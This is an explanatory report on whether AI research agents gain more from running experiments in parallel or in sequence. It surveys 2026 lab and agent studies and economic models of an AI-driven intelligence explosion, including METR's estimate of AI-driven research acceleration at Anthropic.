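In the mathematical problems of the earlier sections, the experimenter knows all the options and how the tests work before the first round. Rounds serve to narrow the options, and one large enough batch can do the same. Some of GPT-5's findings also didn't require several rounds. In Step 5, for example, mixtures with 5 to 10 millimoles of potassium phosphate per litre made plenty of protein, while those with none, or with more than 25, made little or nothing. A single batch covering the whole range could have shown this.

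Other rounds revealed something the plan had left out. Running more plates with the Step 1 ingredients could not have shown the value of an ingredient missing from the list. Extra copies could not fix a faulty design either. In one plate, an error in GPT-5's code for converting units left every well with only glucose and ribose, and no protein formed. The team found only two badly flawed plates among the 480, but in a single large round the same code could have spoiled many plates before anyone saw a result.

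Careful thought can sometimes reveal what a team would otherwise need a round of experiments to learn. GPT-5 justified many of its requests for ingredients with general biochemistry, so the team might have got a similar list by asking for one before Step 0. The noise was harder to foresee, because it depended on how particular solutions behaved in particular machines.

### A signal that drifted

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a fault that only an experiment could reveal. In the study, a group of AI agents chose a question, worked out a theory and tested it on a diamond containing *nitrogen-vacancy centres*, defects whose spins respond to microwave pulses and whose brightness shows the result.

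The agents proved that *L*² + 1 calibration measurements are necessary and sufficient to predict the average response to any sequence of up to *L* pulses, provided that each spin's error stays the same throughout the sequence. For three pulses, that is ten measurements. To test the theory, they planned to use ten calibrations to predict the response to four other sequences. The agent acting as principal investigator rejected the first design because ordinary interpolation would have predicted the same four responses, and correcting the design took no laboratory time.

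The first main run took six hours and met all ten accuracy criteria, but it failed two control tests. The signal rose by 7.6% over the morning, then jumped by 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. The run alternated between two programs every ten minutes, so measurements that should have matched came from different points in the drift. The agents classified the run as inconclusive and kept the criteria unchanged.

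Three more rounds followed. A short pilot run that switched programs every 30 seconds still failed. A second pilot, which made the comparison within a single program, passed. The final six-hour run used this method and passed every test. It measured a contrast of 40.0 ± 0.4 between the four sequences, in the study's units. The predicted contrast was 39.7 ± 1.3, while interpolation predicted zero.

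More equipment could have shortened the six-hour runs, which consisted mostly of repeated measurements. But repeating the faulty protocol on more diamonds in the same room would probably have reproduced the same errors. An experimenter who suspected drift could have tried several protocols in one batch. The original plan used random cycles of 66 seconds, which the agents replaced with the ten-minute blocks. The shorter cycles may not have worked, since even switching every 30 seconds failed.

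The agents' search for a question shows that generating ideas in parallel has a similar limit. Over about 30 hours, the principal investigator rejected 75 proposals. Separate runs of the same model had worked without seeing one another's ideas, and 52 of the first 56 new proposals repeated ideas from a few families that the investigator kept rejecting. After another agent told the proposers to avoid those families, nine new proposals covered seven new directions. As with a batch of near-identical experiments, running more proposers at once added little until they could use earlier results.

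A round reveals a fault only if someone recognises it. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026), an agent working with the same kind of diamond defect missed an error in its frequency calibration until a human gave advice. The researchers later gave three models the records from five points in that project and asked them to analyse the latest data. The oldest model, at its lowest reasoning setting, identified the possible error in 7 of 100 attempts. The newest, at its best setting, did so in 55 of 100.

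### A new hypothesis from a failed one

At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an automated laboratory studies how nutrients affect yeast under chemical stress. The university's September announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), describes it as a closed loop of hypotheses, experiments and interpretation. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) reports that software combined a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast with earlier measurements and produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. A language model then designed experiments to test the most promising ones.

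Each hypothesis was tested on its own plate in a 20-hour cultivation, and none of the first seven depended on the result of another. A laboratory with enough equipment could have tested all seven in one round. Only two of the seven correctly predicted whether the added amino acid would make the yeast more or less resistant to the stress.

One of the failures led to a new hypothesis. The software had predicted that glutamate would make yeast more sensitive to formic acid, but yeast with added glutamate grew better than expected in the acid. The laboratory had also measured the chemicals inside the cells, and the software ranked them by how well they predicted growth. It chose the highest-ranked compound in stock, aminoadipate, which was not among the 16 amino acids on the original list. In the next experiment, aminoadipate partly protected yeast from formic acid. A single round testing all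 1,933 original hypotheses would not have included this experiment, although the measurements from that round could have suggested it for the next.

Stored results can also save a round. Another hypothesis was that proline makes yeast less resistant to formic acid. The aminoadipate experiment had already used proline as a control, so the software retrieved those measurements from its database. They showed no loss of resistance, so the laboratory could give the hypothesis low priority without running another 20-hour cultivation.

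## AI agents that run machine-learning experiments in parallel

An AI agent that improves a computer program can often test a change within minutes and can easily return to any earlier version. Researchers can therefore compare one long series of experiments with several shorter ones that have the same total budget, which the protein team never did. In 2026 several groups ran versions of this comparison with *autoresearch* agents, which edit a program, receive a score from an automatic grader, and use the score to choose the next edit.

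### One agent or four for the same money

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four agents that split the same budget and never saw one another's work. All the agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The budget per run was $40 for the chip task and $20 for each of the other three. In the *nanochat* task, agents edit a script that trains a small language model for five minutes, and the score is the model's prediction error in bits per byte. The table gives averages of three runs.

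| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team that forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHC014, a programming contest problem (thousands of points) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Program for a simulated chip (clock cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle (points) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Nanochat (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Four separate agents scored 21% higher than one on AHC014 but did no better on nanochat. Much of that gain came from avoiding bad runs. The single agent's three results varied widely, and its best was within 5% of the best result from four agents.

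Short sessions also have an advantage when spending is equal, because the model processes its growing history at every turn. On AHC014, 30 more proposals from a single agent cost $6.66 in an old session and $3.44 in a fresh one, so four short sessions probably produced more proposals than one long session for the same money.

Both arrangements eventually stalled. On the chip task, 532 of the single agents' 763 turns produced no new version of the program and used two thirds of the money. In nearly all of those turns, the agent said it had reached a plateau. One agent said so at 1,710 cycles, although it later reached 1,644 and the forgetting team reached 1,077. Communication alone did not solve the problem. After four agents that could read one another's programs stalled on AHC014, 30 more proposals from each raised their best score by only 1.4%.

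Tan and colleagues tested a remedy in which all four agents lose their conversations and the record of earlier attempts at three points in a run, and start again from the best program so far. To isolate the effect of restarting, they either continued or restarted stalled runs on AHC014. Restarting gained 4.5% for a single agent, 7.0% for four separate agents and 9.2% for a communicating team, compared with less than 2% for continuing. It also cost little more than half as much as continuing. In the restarted team runs, the first edits changed a median of 40 lines, compared with 6 when agents continued.

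A single agent also benefits from restarting, so part of the advantage of four short sessions may come from their shorter histories rather than from working in parallel.

### Equal numbers of experiments

In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent, holding the number of experiments equal rather than the budget. The team had nine agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three proposed experiments and six ran them. The agents shared all results, criticized proposals before running them, and regrouped when progress stalled. On nanochat, the team reached an error of about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while the single agent took 65.

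This comparison tests division of labour more than speed, because it shows how well the team chose its experiments but not how long they took. The team also used more of the language model's time. When Gao and colleagues measured elapsed time, going from one graphics processor (GPU) to four cut the time per experiment from 9.7 to 4.4 minutes. The speedup was only 2.2-fold because the agents spend much of the time reasoning, and extra GPUs do not shorten that part.

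The advantage may also be smaller than the comparison of 34 with 65 suggests. In three repeated runs of 62 to 75 experiments, the team ended at 0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795, whereas the single agent had reached 0.9790 after 50. A second test gives stronger evidence of an advantage. Starting from the team's best script, the team accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while a single agent found no improvement in 100. The team's first successful change, which the single agent never proposed, reordered two operations.

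Parallel agents that shared nothing did worse than one agent working alone. They reached only 0.9833 in 50 experiments. They averaged fewer than ten experiments each and could not build on what the others had found.

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the team, which comes close to measuring what is lost by having fewer rounds. The number of rounds in the table is based on the assumption that every agent that runs experiments completes one per round.

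| Agents in the team | Agents that run experiments | Experiments | Rounds | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 51 | 51 | 0.9777 |
| 4 | 2 | 38 | 19 | 0.9778 |
| 9 | 6 | 71 | 12 | 0.9777 |
| 14 | 9 | 50 | 6 | 0.9821 |

The agents actually took turns, so Gao and colleagues projected the number of rounds rather than measuring it. Their projections range from 26 rounds down to 4, which matches dividing the experiments among all the agents, including those that only make proposals. Whether or not those agents are counted, the team could cut its rounds by more than two thirds without a worse result, but the team with the fewest rounds did clearly worse. The best team size varied by task. The two smallest teams did best at predicting how strongly protein variants bind, while the team of nine did best at predicting a drug side effect.

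### What sharing adds

How much a team of agents gains from sharing depends on how its members use what they receive. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of organizing four agents that try to speed up GPU programs. The agents worked independently, shared their findings, or shared their findings and had specialized roles. A role gave an agent its own research orientation, background knowledge and procedures, but every agent worked on the whole task. The researchers tested four tasks with two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and seven of the eight task-model combinations produced working programs.

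Sharing alone made the final program faster in five of the seven cases. In the other two, both with Luna, it made the program 13% and 31% slower. Sharing with roles gave the fastest program in all seven cases, with running times 2% to 28% below those of independent agents. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so some of the smaller differences may be luck. They suggest that broad sharing can push agents towards the same approach, and that a finding from one program can mislead an agent whose program is different.

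Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, looked for the best size for a group of agents that share with one another. They ran up to 100 Qwen3.8-27B agents for 12 hours each on 12 tasks. Ten teams of ten, sharing only within their team, beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the tasks. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested that setup.

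A simple model explains why adding more independent agents soon stops helping much. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. So 90 more agents add only about one standard deviation. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. From these figures, the model predicts 82 points for the best of 100 single agents and 92 for the best of ten teams. A single team of 100 produces only one score, and teams of 100 averaged lower scores than teams of 64 on all four tasks.

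Wang and colleagues also compared running one agent for longer with running two in parallel, using the same number of agent-hours. On the network task, extending a single agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised the average by 0.7 points. Adding a second agent for the original 6 hours raised it by 5.4 points and took half as long.

### Ideas fixed in advance and ideas in rounds

None of these comparisons is between a batch fixed in advance and an adaptive plan, because even independent agents adapt to their own results. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) came closer by testing six search strategies on 18 machine-learning problems. Every strategy used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and had three runs of 100 experiments on each problem. The score was the improvement on held-out test data as a share of the measure's full range.

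A greedy agent, which makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the score rises, averaged 0.192. A much more elaborate tree search averaged 0.193. AI Scientist v1, which writes a batch of ideas at the start and develops each one without using results from the others, averaged 0.132. Two of the 18 problems account for more than four fifths of its shortfall against the greedy agent, and it scored higher than that agent on six. Another tree search, which does use earlier results, also averaged 0.132, so access to earlier results does not guarantee that an agent will use them well.

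Zou and colleagues found that greedy search did best where small changes often helped, and fell behind where most changes failed. They therefore built an agent that searches greedily until it stalls, then develops several of the best versions it has found as separate branches. Its average score of 0.208 was the highest of all.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used true batches. In each round, a language model proposed 80 ideas for training nanoGPT, a small model, and an automated system implemented and tested them in parallel. In later rounds, part of the batch combined ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the rest had to differ from earlier ideas. With GPT-5, the first round was about as good as 80 independent ideas, as expected. After the second and third rounds, the best result was clearly better than the best of 160 or 240 ideas generated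 without feedback.

Further rounds helped only some models. Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving and found its best nanoGPT idea in the tenth round. That idea cut the training time needed to reach a target error from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the best human entry in a public contest took 2.1 minutes. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet levelled off early. On a second problem, training a model to solve mathematics questions, Sonnet had its best result by the third round.

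### Duplicated ideas and early commitment

Language models can fill a batch of experiment ideas with near-duplicates. When Si and colleagues drew 128 nanoGPT ideas from Qwen3-30B, 51 were versions of just two ideas. After 68 rounds of training the model to propose ideas that scored well, 119 of 128 were versions of those two. The average score rose but the best did not, because the training rewarded safe ideas that were easy to implement. Many rounds therefore don't help if each round narrows the next to what already works.

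Separate agents can also start with different approaches and then get stuck on them. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, ran eight copies of one agent on the same problem. The copies' final scores ranged from 68 to 100, and each copy mostly kept refining variations of one approach. The researchers call these regions of similar solutions *idea basins*. Running several agents helps because one may start in a better basin, but if the runs stay separate, the work of the lower-scoring agents is wasted.

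Cai and colleagues propose fork-and-flush, a method that alternates between parallel and sequential work. Four agents start separately, and the best one continues alone. After one third of the budget, and again after two thirds, four agents with empty conversations start from the current agent's files, and the best of them takes over. Unlike Tan and colleagues' method, fork-and-flush keeps all the accumulated files.

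On 13 tasks with equal computing budgets, this method averaged 0.78 on a common scale, compared with 0.54 for the best of four separate runs and 0.47 for one long run. The agents used GPT-5.6 Terra on 11 tasks and GPT-5.5 on two. Each parallel branch gets about 6% of the budget, so the longest chain of dependent work uses about 46% of it, compared with 100% for one long run and 25% for four separate runs. The method with the middle chain length scored highest, but clearing the conversation also helped. On 11 of the tasks, a single run scored 0.45. Clearing the conversation alone raised the score to 0.55, branching alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71.

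A long chain is valuable on some tasks, though the averages don't show it. On a code-breaking problem, one long run averaged 155 points, compared with 145 for fork-and-flush and 141 for the best of four. On AHC014, where Tan and colleagues saw a gain of 21%, Cai and colleagues found that four separate runs did slightly worse than one. The models and budgets differed, and results varied so much between runs that neither finding is firm.

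*RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from parallel work on a slower task, in which agents running Kimi K3 had hours to train a small language model for seven benchmarks. Replacing parallel workers with serial exploration lowered the average score from 54.5 to 44.9. The parallel version may have scored higher partly because it used more computing power, but Du and colleagues did not measure how busy the processors were.

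### From five-minute experiments to research that takes weeks

These tasks are good for studying how agents search, because researchers can repeat a whole project several times and score every attempt in the same way. They are less useful for studying how long research takes. A run of 100 experiments on FML-bench took about 30 hours, but would take almost two years if each experiment took a week. The agents' reasoning would then add little to the total, so extra processors would speed up independent experiments almost in proportion to the number of processors, but would not shorten a chain of dependent ones.

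Fast, automatic scoring also makes parallel work look easier than it often is. Taking the best of 100 attempts requires a reliable way to tell which is best. Tan and colleagues' agents can restart from the best program and forget almost everything else because that program contains most of what they have learned. In a project whose main result is that several explanations are wrong, such a restart would lose that knowledge. Success on a small task may also not carry over to a large one, and Si and colleagues did not test their best ideas at a larger scale.

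For more open-ended questions, the evidence is thin. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents handled the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected both results. Each agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, even though automated reviews pointed out many of the problems. Both finished with more than half of the money unspent. More rounds would have helped these agents only if they had used them to reconsider their approach.

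### A grid of agents and rounds

An experiment could measure the tradeoff directly by varying the number of agents and the number of rounds separately while keeping total computing equal. As in the bandit model of Tao and colleagues, agents would adapt to their own results within a round and exchange results only at its end. Each agent would then start a new conversation with the best program and a summary of every experiment. The table shows how many experiments each agent would run per round if the total were 256.

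| Agents | 1 round | 4 rounds | 16 rounds | 64 rounds | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 256 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 64 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 | – | 16 |
| 64 | 4 | 1 | – | – | 4 |

A single agent can't exchange results with others, so any gain from more rounds comes from restarting. A larger gain with several agents would indicate the value of sharing. Comparing different numbers of agents in the same column shows what is lost when the chain of experiments gets shorter. In the cells with a 1, each round is a true batch.

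Two searches that run the same number of experiments can cost different amounts. *Auto-Alpha* (2026), which describes agents that search for signals in financial data, points out that failed runs, model calls and data processing also use computing. Researchers should therefore set the budget in money, including the cost of the agents' reasoning, and also record the number of experiments and the elapsed time. They should judge the final programs on data that the agents never saw, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

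The number of repetitions matters as much as the layout. In Gao and colleagues' repeated runs on nanochat, the final error had a standard deviation of about 0.0010. Their team and the single agent differed by 0.0013 after 50 experiments. Researchers would need about ten runs in each cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The 13 cells would then take 33,280 five-minute experiments, or about 2,800 GPU-hours, not counting the agents' reasoning.

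One such grid would show how much quality is lost at a fixed number of experiments. Repeating it with totals of 64 and 1,024 experiments would show how many extra experiments make up for a shorter chain, a number that growth models of research effort have to assume. Running it on tasks whose experiments take five minutes, an hour and a day would show whether the results change as experiments get slower.

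## Whether more parallel researchers can speed up AI progress

Once AI systems can do research, a company can add researchers by running more copies of them. Forecasters disagree about how much faster AI would then improve. Part of the dispute is about how much it helps to add researchers when they all work at the same time.

### The standard growth equation

Economists usually describe technological progress with an equation of this form:

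*g* = *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, *g* is its growth rate, *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and *c* is a constant. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. It is usually below one, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the effort gives ten times the rate of progress. The shortfall from a proportional speedup is called the *parallelization penalty*.

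Growth records alone aren't enough to determine λ. If technology has grown at a steady rate, *R*^λ must have risen as fast as *A*^β, so we can infer only the ratio of λ to β. Suppose that the quality of AI algorithms has grown steadily, at twice the rate of research effort. Both a λ of 1 with a β of 0.5 and a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.25 fit this history. But if research effort suddenly rose a hundredfold, progress would speed up a hundredfold under the first pair and only tenfold under the second.

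If AI does all the research, and better algorithms let the same computers run proportionally more AI researchers, then *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so progress keeps accelerating if λ is larger than β. Forecasters call this feedback loop an *intelligence explosion*. The ratio of λ to β can therefore be evidence that an intelligence explosion will happen, but it doesn't show how fast it would be.

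To estimate λ separately, economists would need cases where research effort changed sharply but the problems stayed equally difficult. People debating AI progress often assume values instead. A 2025 post, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, uses about 0.7 when a company's research staff grows from 800 to 4,000 and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. Both values are deliberately cautious, and the second is lower to allow for a penalty that grows with staff size.

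### Trammell's ceiling on useful effort

With a fixed λ, adding effort can speed up research without limit. If λ is 0.5, a billion times the effort makes progress about 31,600 times as fast, so a year's progress takes 17 minutes. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers worked on it, they couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

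Trammell therefore adds a second input, *parallelization technology*, meaning anything that helps researchers divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Examples include a simulator accurate enough to test many changes to the factory at once and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Useful effort is then the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that can be used with current parallelization technology. Trammell develops the theory in the paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

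The serial depth of experiments (how many must run one after another) and the need for coordination limit how much effort AI research can absorb. A million researchers are useful only if they can pursue different plans and learn from one another's results. Trying everything at once is impossible. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and storing them with today's technology would take equipment far larger than the observable universe.

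The outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. In an invented example, each doubling of algorithm quality doubles the number of AI researchers, but the next takes 1.5 times as much work. The first doubling takes a year, λ is 1, and research effort starts at the ceiling. The table gives Trammell's three cases, where the frontier's advance is measured by how much more work the next doubling takes.

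| How fast the ceiling rises | Rise per doubling in the example | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | 2 times or more | Each doubling takes 25% less time than the last, and all of them together take 4 years |
| Faster than the frontier, but slower than research effort | 1.6 times | Each doubling takes 6% less time, and all of them together take 16 years |
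| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | 1.5 times | Every doubling takes a year |

The first case is the conventional explosion. In the second, the explosion still happens but takes four times as long. In the third, automation can raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating. Trammell thinks the ceiling has usually risen fast enough that a shortage of researchers mattered more than the ceiling did. Past growth rates are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the number of researchers rose much faster than before.

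Trammell does not predict that the ceiling will prevent an explosion, and says that hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises. One proposed experiment would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed time. It would have to separate the penalty for working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. It should also show how many more agents can usefully be added when coordination tools improve. The paper also suggests studying past improvements to see whether each one works without the others, in which case researchers could have found them all at once, or whether they work only in combination, in which case researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

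*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks when a crash programme could produce human-level AI, points out that money speeds up a project more easily when researchers can try several approaches in parallel, and less easily when each sub-problem depends on the solution to another or when feedback is slow.

Even when approaches are independent, there is a limit to how much testing them in parallel can speed up a project. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, studied projects with many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success. Suppose each approach has a 1% chance of success and takes one month to test, and the project ends after the first month with a success. The project then takes at least one month, however many approaches are tested at once.

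| Approaches tested at once | Average months | Average number of approaches tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 105 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 158 |
| 500 | 1.01 | 503 |

The first tenfold increase in approaches makes the project almost ten times as fast. Going from 100 approaches to 500 makes it only 1.6 times as fast, and the project takes at least a month however many approaches there are. So a single exponent doesn't fit even this simple project.

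### Faster researchers instead of more researchers

AI researchers could also differ from human ones in ways that avoid the parallelization penalty. They could think faster and so finish each step in a chain sooner. They could become better at choosing experiments and so need fewer steps. New copies could skip years of training by starting with everything earlier copies knew, and they could share code and results. Trammell accepts all these points and expects the last to bring a large one-time rise in the ceiling.

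Current AI systems that work as researchers think alike, which is a disadvantage. As Trammell puts it, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make their AI systems more varied than a human team of the same size.

*Slow corporations* tries to estimate the effect of speed by comparing three imaginary companies that use the same total computing power.

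| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading company's after rapid hiring | Level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a human. A calendar year feels like 50 years to them, so in each of those subjective years, 10 million chips do only as much work as 200,000 chips would do in a calendar year.

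The argument starts from SlowCorp, which has so little time and so few staff that it would probably achieve at most what NormalCorp achieves in a tenth of a year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold. The post's best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who expects automation to help much less has to explain why slowing researchers down would affect progress so much more than speeding them up.

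The companies differ mostly in speed. With the assumed exponents, five times the staff is equivalent to about 3.1 times the effort (5^0.7), and fifty times the staff is equivalent to about 3.2 times the effort (50^0.3). Working time changes by a factor of about 50 at each step. So the comparison is compatible with Trammell's view that extra researchers soon stop helping much.

The comparison also leaves out the serial depth of experiments. Taken literally, AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years on one training run with 50,000 chips. In calendar time, that run would have to finish in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if the work can be spread over that many. The post tells readers to ignore this advantage, along with any trouble SlowCorp would have fitting its experiments into a week. For research in which the wait for experiments to finish matters, the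 speedup could be much smaller than 20.

The post considers several other reasons why the two steps might differ:

- A week may be too short to start a project at all, so SlowCorp could suffer more from lost time than AutomatedCorp gains from extra time.
- Removing the best researchers may do more harm than raising everyone else to their level does good.
- Labour and computing power may currently be in balance. A farmer with a hundredth of the water grows far less wheat, but a hundred times the water hardly helps without more land.

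In response to the last point, the post argues that the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, so there is no reason to think today's balance is special. It also imagines aliens who do AI research at one-fiftieth of human speed. They could make the same comparison and might think their own speed was close to the useful maximum, although the human example shows that it isn't.

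A commenter objected that the important quantity is the number of experiments on models close in size to the largest ones, and that this number has not grown along with total computing power. The post's author replied that a company could aim for smaller models and run many experiments near that size. The author estimated that using 1,000 times less training computation would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which much faster research could make up for. The commenter agreed that this might work, but doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on models as small as GPT-2, which aren't capable enough for such experiments to show anything.

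### Computing power and training time as bottlenecks

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from data on past progress that the feedback from better AI researchers could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The speed of this feedback loop still depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

People often assume that labour and computing power can partly replace each other. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With the same computing power, a hundred times the labour gives about 12.6 times the progress, and progress has no upper limit as labour grows. AutomatedCorp's speed and staff together give it about 160 times NormalCorp's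 labour, so the formula predicts a speedup of about 16, before any allowance for better researchers. That is close to the post's guess of 20.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*. It is 1 in this formula, and a lower value means the scarcer input matters more. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on both inputs, ten times the labour gives 1.8 times the progress, and even unlimited labour gives only twice the progress. The disagreement over computing power is therefore largely about this number. People who argue that researchers can design experiments that need less computing power, or choose experiments better, are arguing for a higher elasticity.

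The same reasoning applies to tasks that AI can't yet do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that if AI can do a share α of research tasks, even unlimited computing power can multiply research capacity by at most 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. If σ is 0.5, this limit is 4 when AI can do half of the tasks, 100 when it can do 90%, and 10,000 when it can do 99%. Unlike Trammell's ceiling, this limit disappears when AI can do every task.

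Training time can also slow the research cycle. Suppose a cycle consists of four days of thinking and coding and one day of training. Researchers who work 50 times as fast cut the cycle from 5 days to about 1.1, so progress is 4.6 times as fast. Adding a thousand researchers who work at the old speed allows a thousand more cycles at once, but each cycle still takes five days. Larger training batches can shorten the training run, but the benefit declines quickly beyond the critical batch size.

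If each generation of AI needs a month of training before it can help build the next, there can be at most 12 generations a year. But training runs can get shorter. If one generation's research makes training four times as efficient, a company can halve the length of the next run and still give the new model the equivalent of twice as much training. Training time therefore slows the cycle of AI improving AI but doesn't necessarily stop it, as long as training keeps getting more efficient and the other steps can also run faster.

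### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026 the AI evaluation organization METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, after its staff had spent eleven weeks there interviewing researchers and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measure, an index of benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

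METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. The assessment therefore covers human researchers with AI assistance, and gives little direct evidence of what a huge population of independent AI researchers could do.

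*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

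Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used the public figures to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The estimate has four steps:

1. Overall progress has doubled in speed.
2. Progress comes partly from more training computation, which did not speed up. Software must therefore be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
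3. Software progress depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If they are equally important and computing power is unchanged, labour must have risen by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
4. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase in labour must by now be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure of about twelvefold. Cotra describes the tenfold increase as ten days of work for every day that passes, and stresses that it doesn't mean replacing each researcher with a team of ten. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved as much no matter how many people it hired.

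Tadepalli questions the third step because, if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. METR's finding about training computation does not rule this out. In Greenblatt's formula, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if computing power stays the same, but only 2.5 times the labour if computing power grows by the same factor. After allowing for an increase in computing power for experiments, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

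### Speed and numbers in the same data

None of these figures shows whether AI helped by making researchers faster or by adding the equivalent of more researchers. Cotra's tenfold increase is calculated from total progress and a formula for labour. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many workers at the old speed would produce the same result as everyone working ten times as fast. If λ is 0.3, it would take about 2,150 times as many. Some of the increase could therefore come from many copies of an AI system writing code and running tests in parallel, even though it is expressed as extra speed.

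Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the unit more precisely. A fourfold *serial labor acceleration* means that a company would be equally happy to have its present AI tools or to have no AI but employees who did everything four times as fast. This measures the value of the AI's help, whatever form it takes. A reader commenting on Redwood's blog points out that even these faster employees would write less code than ordinary ones with AI, because writing it by hand would still take more work, and that they would spend more of their time on other tasks.

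If Tadepalli's explanation is right, parallel work played a larger role, since more computing power for experiments usually means more experiments at once. But without figures on the length, size and number of Anthropic's experiments, we can't tell how much of the acceleration came from running more of them.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running many agents in parallel will dramatically increase capability. Acceleration at Anthropic does not refute this view if most of it came from faster work. The agent experiments in the previous section are more direct evidence, and they partly support Naam because adding separate agents soon stopped helping much. But sharing results usually helped, so the limit depends partly on how the agents work together.

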